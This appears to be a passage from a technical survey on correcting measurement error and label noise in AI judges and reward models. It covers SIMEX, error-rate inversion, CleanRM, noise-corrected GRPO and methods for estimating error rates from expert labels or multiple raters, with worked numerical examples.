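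In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) applied SIMEX to ratings from an AI judge, GPT-5.4. The judge scored 16,940 answers from research interviews on qualities such as clarity and relevance, and on how much each answer contributed to the study's findings. Clarity had almost no estimated effect on contribution, and Ivey and colleagues used SIMEX to check whether noise in the clarity scores had hidden one. After the correction, the coefficient for clarity was still only 0.011. The coefficient for relevance to the research question rose from 0.922 to 1.320, while that for spontaneity fell from 0.093 to 0.002. This would be expected if the judge measured relevance poorly and part of its effect had been attributed to spontaneity. However, the same judge scored both the qualities and the contribution, so the errors may be correlated, and SIMEX with independent noise does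 not correct for that.

Disattenuation and SIMEX are better suited to correcting studies of reward models than to correcting the models themselves. A reward model trained on ratings treats them as the outcome to predict, so dividing its scores by the reliability ratio would usually exaggerate differences between scores that were already correct.

### Inverting an error rate

Labels with two values have a simpler correction. If random flips reverse a fraction e of the labels, solving the flip-noise formula for the original frequency gives

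P = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e).

If 80.46% of labels favour response A and e is 0.1, then P is 88% and the reward gap is 2. Without the correction, the gap would be 1.42.

The result is sensitive to mistakes in e. If the developer estimates e as 0.15, P comes out at 93.5% and the gap at 2.67. With an estimate of 0.2, P comes out above 100%, which no gap can produce. The result is even more sensitive when the true gap is large. If the true gap is 4 and e is 0.1, estimating e as 0.11 gives a gap of 5.2.

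Using one average error rate for domains with different rates can make the bias between them worse. Suppose the true gap is 2 in both domains, and flips reverse 5% of code labels and 15% of poem labels.

| Correction | Learned gap: code | Learned gap: poems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| Average rate of 10% for both | 2.56 | 1.61 |
| Each domain's own rate | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Before correction, the gap for code is 1.4 times as large as the gap for poems. If the developer corrects both with the average error rate, it becomes 1.6 times as large, because this corrects code too much and poems too little.

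An evaluation can even get the direction of a change wrong in this way. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers an AI judge that grades answers from an old and a new version of a system. The new version's true pass rate is 65%, 2 points higher than the old version's, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from it. The judge's other errors shrink the measured gain from 2 points to 1.7, and the lower recognition rate subtracts another 1.95, so the judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. Rescaling the difference by a common factor would restore the true gain only if the judge were equally accurate on both versions.

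In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with unequal error rates. They turned the labels in three datasets into yes-or-no judgments of single responses, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the rest with a probability that varied by response. Their method predicts two error rates for each response, one for each direction of error. It fits the rates so that the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar text, then uses them to build a training loss that equals the loss on clean labels on average if the rates are right. The table gives the share of the variance in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

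| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single rate was better than no correction, but using separate rates was better still on every dataset. Part of that difference may arise because the single rate also had to be the same for both directions of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise reports small gains on these datasets from an older method that uses shared rates, such as a rise from 0.642 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

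Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train language models with GRPO. On one safety test, a Qwen model scored 0.794 with their correction and 0.665 with no correction. These results are good evidence that separate rates can help when noise is unequal, but the noise consisted of artificial label flips. The tests also measure overall accuracy, not whether the noisier responses had been getting too much or too little reward.

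### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues apply the same inversion later, while the language model is training. Their method treats a reward model as a judge that marks answers right or wrong, with a false positive rate ρ⁺ and a false negative rate ρ⁻. It replaces each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would without errors.

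GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel this change, so the method divides instead by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without the errors. In tests on school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, the full correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. Correcting the rewards without adjusting the divisor lowered accuracy to 72.8% with the first reward model and raised it slightly, to 73.1%, with the second.

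Most of the experiments used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. The largest gain with a real reward model was on the mathematics problems, where a small Llama model trained with AceMath-7B improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for the Qwen model and 0.1 for the Llama model.

Removing bias may explain little of these gains. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of error rates for all prompts, and Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1 / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). For AceMath-7B, with estimated rates of 0.020 and 0.392, that factor is 1.7. A developer could get the same effect from a smaller KL penalty and a larger learning rate. In one test with artificial noise, the Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfect rewards, which suggests that the original training settings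 were not optimal.

Multiplying all advantages by a common factor also leaves the balance between domains unchanged. If flips reverse 5% of rewards for code and 15% for poems, correcting each domain with its own rate would multiply the advantages by 1.11 for code and 1.43 for poems, which would restore the balance. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by prompt to future work.

### Error rates from expert labels

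The most direct way to estimate error rates is to have experts label a small sample and count how often the ordinary labels differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for AI judges, using answers that people have also graded. The sample must represent the correct and incorrect answers that the judge will grade. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers or planting bugs, so their false positive rates may not hold for the mistakes that language models make.

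When noise differs between domains, the developer needs a sample from each one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend dividing the expert-labelled set by any subgroups the researcher plans to compare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that lets a judge's error rates differ between kinds of output. But small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rates. If e is 0.1, a sample of 100 labels estimates it with a standard error of 0.03. In the example with a true gap of 2, an estimate of e that is one standard error too low gives a corrected gap of 1.77, and one that is one standard error too high gives 2.33.

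Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether correcting an AI judge's errors reduces the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy. The variance of the corrected estimate depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. Halving that gap quadruples the variance if the rest stays the same. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly, and on a second benchmark none did. Correction is better suited to reward models, because one estimated error rate can be used to correct thousands of training labels.

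Comparisons need particular care because an expert label shows which response is better but not by how much. In the example with a gap of 2 and 10% flips, raters choose the worse response 19.5% of the time, partly because of flips and partly because, under the Bradley-Terry model, they sometimes prefer the worse response even without flips. A developer who used 19.5% as the flip rate would conclude that P is 100% and the gap infinite. The developer could instead estimate the flip rate from pairs in which one response is so much better that raters would choose the other only by mistake.

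Pairs with a large true gap reveal little about a larger noise scale. If raters of poems have a noise scale of 2 and no flips, they choose the worse poem only 1.8% of the time when the true gap is 8. For a pair with a true gap of 2, correcting for a flip rate of 1.8% would raise the learned gap from 1.00 to just 1.04.

Experts also make mistakes. If raters are wrong on 10% of labels and experts on 5%, and their errors are independent, the two groups disagree on 14% of labels, so the developer overestimates the raters' error rate. If the raters instead make every mistake that the experts make, the two groups disagree on only 5%, so the developer underestimates it.

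### Error rates from several imperfect labels

Three imperfect labels per item can replace the expert if their errors are independent. Suppose each item has a true yes-or-no answer, and rater i gives the wrong one with probability eᵢ. For any two raters, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ). Call this A. Three raters give three such equations, which lead to

(1 − 2e₁)² = A₁₂ × A₁₃ / A₂₃.

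If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of A are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is 0.64, so rater 1 is wrong 10% of the time, assuming the raters do better than chance. Two raters would not be enough, since one equation cannot determine two error rates.

This method fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose confident falsehoods fool all three raters on the same tenth of the items, and the raters behave as before on the rest. They agree more often, and the formula puts rater 1's error rate at about 10% when the true rate is 19%.

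Unequal noise can cause a similar problem even if raters make mistakes independently within each domain. If three equally good raters are each wrong on 5% of programs and 35% of poems, their average error rate on an equal mix is 20%, but the formula gives 16%. When one rater is wrong about an item, the item is more likely to be a poem, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. A developer can avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each domain.

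*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) takes this further by letting each labeller's error rate depend on features of the text, such as its difficulty. Labellers' errors then need to be independent only among texts with the same true label and the same features. The method can therefore handle poems that are hard for everyone if the features identify them, but not a shared misconception that the features don't capture. Egami and Shin designed it for social scientists who use AI labels in statistical analyses. They also provide tests that can reveal some violations of independence when there are more than three labels.

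Asking one AI judge many times is a poor substitute for independent labels. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, each of which judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. If r is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, n judgments carry as much information as

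n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. A standard model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Allowing for the correlation gave much better results, but in general that requires at least five judgments per item.

Repeated ratings by people can have the same fault. If two ratings each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, but 0.3 of that covariance comes from a shared preference for length, the reliability ratio is 0.35 instead of 0.5. Deconvolution would also leave the shared error in place, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels that error.
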